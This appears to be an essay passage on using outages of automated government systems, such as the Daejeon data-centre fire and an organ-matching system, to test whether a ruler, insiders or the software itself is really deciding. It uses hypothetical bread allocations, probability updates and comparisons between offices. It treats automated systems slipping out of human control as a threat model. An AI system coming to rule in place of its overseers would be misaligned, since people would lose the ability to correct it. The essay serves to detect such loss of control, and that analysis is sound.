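To learn whether a system was ruling, an observer has to look at what people decide while it is off. Most of the systems that stopped in Daejeon stored records or passed them on, but one, which matched donated organs with patients, was closer to making decisions. While it was down, the health ministry said staff would allocate organs by hand according to urgency, as Asia Business Daily's *Organ Transplant Management System Down, Emergency Allocations Handled Manually* reports.

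Once the system is restored, someone could enter the same donors and patients and see whom it would have chosen. If it would have given a tenth of the organs to different people, the software clearly mattered to those patients. But it was not ruling as long as the ministry could change its criteria.

In an autocracy, the decisions to watch are those where the system's usual output conflicts with something the ruler is known to want. Suppose the president has promised cheap bread to poor districts for years, but the grain system approves only 10 per cent of their applications. The system fails for six weeks, and clerks approve 60 per cent by hand. When it comes back, approvals return to 10 per cent. That return suggests the outage caused the rise, since a lasting change might have had another cause, such as a new budget.

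The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If decisions move towards the president's wishes, the system may have been blocking those wishes. If decisions move away from his wishes, the system had probably been imposing them on reluctant officials, which is evidence that he was in control. If decisions move towards what the security chief wants, the chief may have used the confusion to take over, whoever was ruling before.

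Decisions may move towards the president's declared wishes while the system is down even if he still controls it. He may have promised bread in public and privately told the ministry to set the system to refuse it. The clerks, who knew only his speeches, would then have approved applications he wanted rejected. His reaction afterwards could settle the matter. If he cancels the clerks' approvals, he probably wanted the refusals. If he praises the clerks and orders the system to follow their example, but it still approves only 10 per cent of applications, his wishes are not deciding who gets bread.

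Another change during the same six weeks, such as a bad harvest, might make every office more generous, so the observer should compare offices that lost the system with similar offices that kept it. If approvals rose from 10 to 60 per cent where the system was down and from 10 to 25 per cent where it was running, the outage accounts for 35 of the 50 points. A slow recovery like South Korea's helps this comparison because some offices get their systems back weeks before others.

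Suppose disputes over bread kept ending the same way while the president lay unconscious for three months, but shifted towards his old wishes when the system failed. The priors used earlier were 90 per cent for ruler control, 8 per cent for insider rule and 2 per cent for system rule. If we guess that this pattern would appear in 1, 15 and 40 per cent of such cases respectively, the probabilities become about 31 per cent for ruler control, 41 per cent for insider rule and 28 per cent for system rule. The pattern is strong evidence against ruler control, but it makes insider rule, rather than system rule, the most likely explanation.

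### Interruptions that reveal little

Many absences are too short to show anything. When a president leaves for two weeks, the annual budget and the president's standing orders remain in force. Jones and Olken compared five-year averages, though an observer with access to individual decisions would need less time. A ministry can also run for months on habit. A ruler's absence will probably show first in decisions that habit can't settle, such as whom to appoint to a vacant command or how to respond to a neighbour's invasion.

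A ruler who is out of sight may still be giving orders. Iran's unseen leader reportedly deals with visitors and couriers, so he does not count as absent for this test. Only a dead or completely incapacitated ruler does, and regimes hide incapacity. Bouteflika's government carried on for six years after his stroke, and outsiders could not agree on who was running it.

The value of an interruption as evidence depends on its cause. Jones and Olken excluded assassinations because the events behind a murder might also change policy, and system outages can raise the same problem. If the security chief's men cut the power to the data centre during a struggle with the president, any change in policy that week may come from the struggle rather than the outage. An outage caused by a battery fire is much better evidence because the fire is unlikely to be connected to politics.

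Outages as large as the one in Daejeon are rare, and an autocracy would probably not publish regular counts of restored systems. Outsiders might notice that government websites had gone offline, or see signs like the out-of-service document kiosk that The Korea Times photographed for *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025). The failure of a system used only inside the palace would reveal the most, but outsiders would find it harder to detect.

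Good engineering will make such evidence rarer still. After the fire, South Korea's parliament approved 343.4 billion won to improve backup systems and gradually move the ageing Daejeon centre. If a second site can take over at once, nobody will have to make decisions by hand during the next fire. An autocrat's engineers would have ordinary reasons to want the same protection for his systems.

A ruler who suspects that he has become a figurehead could switch the system off for a week and watch what his officials do. He should not announce the date, because with a few days' warning the ministry could have the system write the week's decisions in advance for the clerks to copy out.
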